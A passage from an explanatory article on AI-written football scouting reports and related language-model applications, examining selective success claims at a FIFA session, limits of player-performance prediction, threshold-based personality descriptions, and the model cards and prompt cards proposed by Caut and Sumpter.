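At a FIFA session in May 2026, Sumpter presented results from clubs. Hammarby used data to define a style of play, which then influenced its choice of head coach and its transfers, and its men's and women's teams both finished second in Sweden in 2025. Wycombe Wanderers worked on attacking throw-ins, while Burton Albion and Degerfors changed how they played and avoided relegation. Sumpter, whose company sells the service, chose these success stories. They don't show how the clubs would have done without it, or how many other clubs tried similar methods and were relegated. FIFA's summary also calls the whole approach "AI", so the cases can't show what language models contributed.

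### Misleading texts and hidden judgements

According to the session's summary, clubs in four countries used AI to predict how possible signings might perform. This is in tension with Sumpter's own online course. In Soccermatics' *Case study*, he uses the phrase "AI snakeoil" for products that claim to calculate how many extra points a new player would bring. He argues that machine-learning models are simplified representations of their data, that detailed prediction is impossible, and that people have to supply the context. He was writing about machine learning in general, and a rough forecast of a player's form is more modest than a points total. But his warning also applies to Earpiece's view of Walta, and a confident paragraph can make a weak forecast look better than a bare number would.

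Twelve's publicity does not always leave much room for human judgement. In *AI Automated Opposition Analysis*, the notice for a masterclass by Sumpter and Markou advertises a tool that removes the need to go through hours of football by hand. But an analyst would need to watch the matches to notice what the data leave out. Persson acknowledges in *AI in Sports is Inevitable* that Twelve's data mostly record actions on the ball, and can miss runs off the ball and much defensive work. Several analysts, quoted anonymously in the same article, feared that clubs short of money would rely on AI alone. Those clubs also gain most from a cheap service, so the risk is hard to avoid.

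Outside football, the choice of words can do more harm. The personality application describes people as "outgoing and energetic" if their extroversion score is above average and "solitary and reserved" if it is below. Two people with almost identical answers can therefore get opposite descriptions, softened only by an adverb. The template refers to the person as "the candidate", and the authors mention human resources managers as possible readers, so these descriptions could conceivably affect who gets a job.

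Caut and colleagues thought the international survey was possibly their hardest case ethically, because a text about a country can easily become a generalisation about its people. For each application, they published a model card, a document that sets out the data, thresholds, intended use and ethical concerns. In the survey's card, they map where participants live and warn against applying the results to wider populations.

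In *What You Prompt Is What You Get*, Caut and Sumpter (2026) propose a similar document for prompts, called a prompt card. It would record which language model a system uses, what the prompt is for, what background it supplies, how the developers tested it and what ethical questions it raises. They argue that prompt cards would reveal design decisions that are usually hidden, and that they offer an alternative to benchmarks for judging texts whose quality is partly a matter of taste.

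Disclosing the method would help with the thresholds, since a scout could see that "average" ends at −0.5 and disagree. It is less convincing as a replacement for measuring accuracy. The paper containing the mistake about Kane's key passes explained its method in full, and finding the mistake still required comparing the text with the label.
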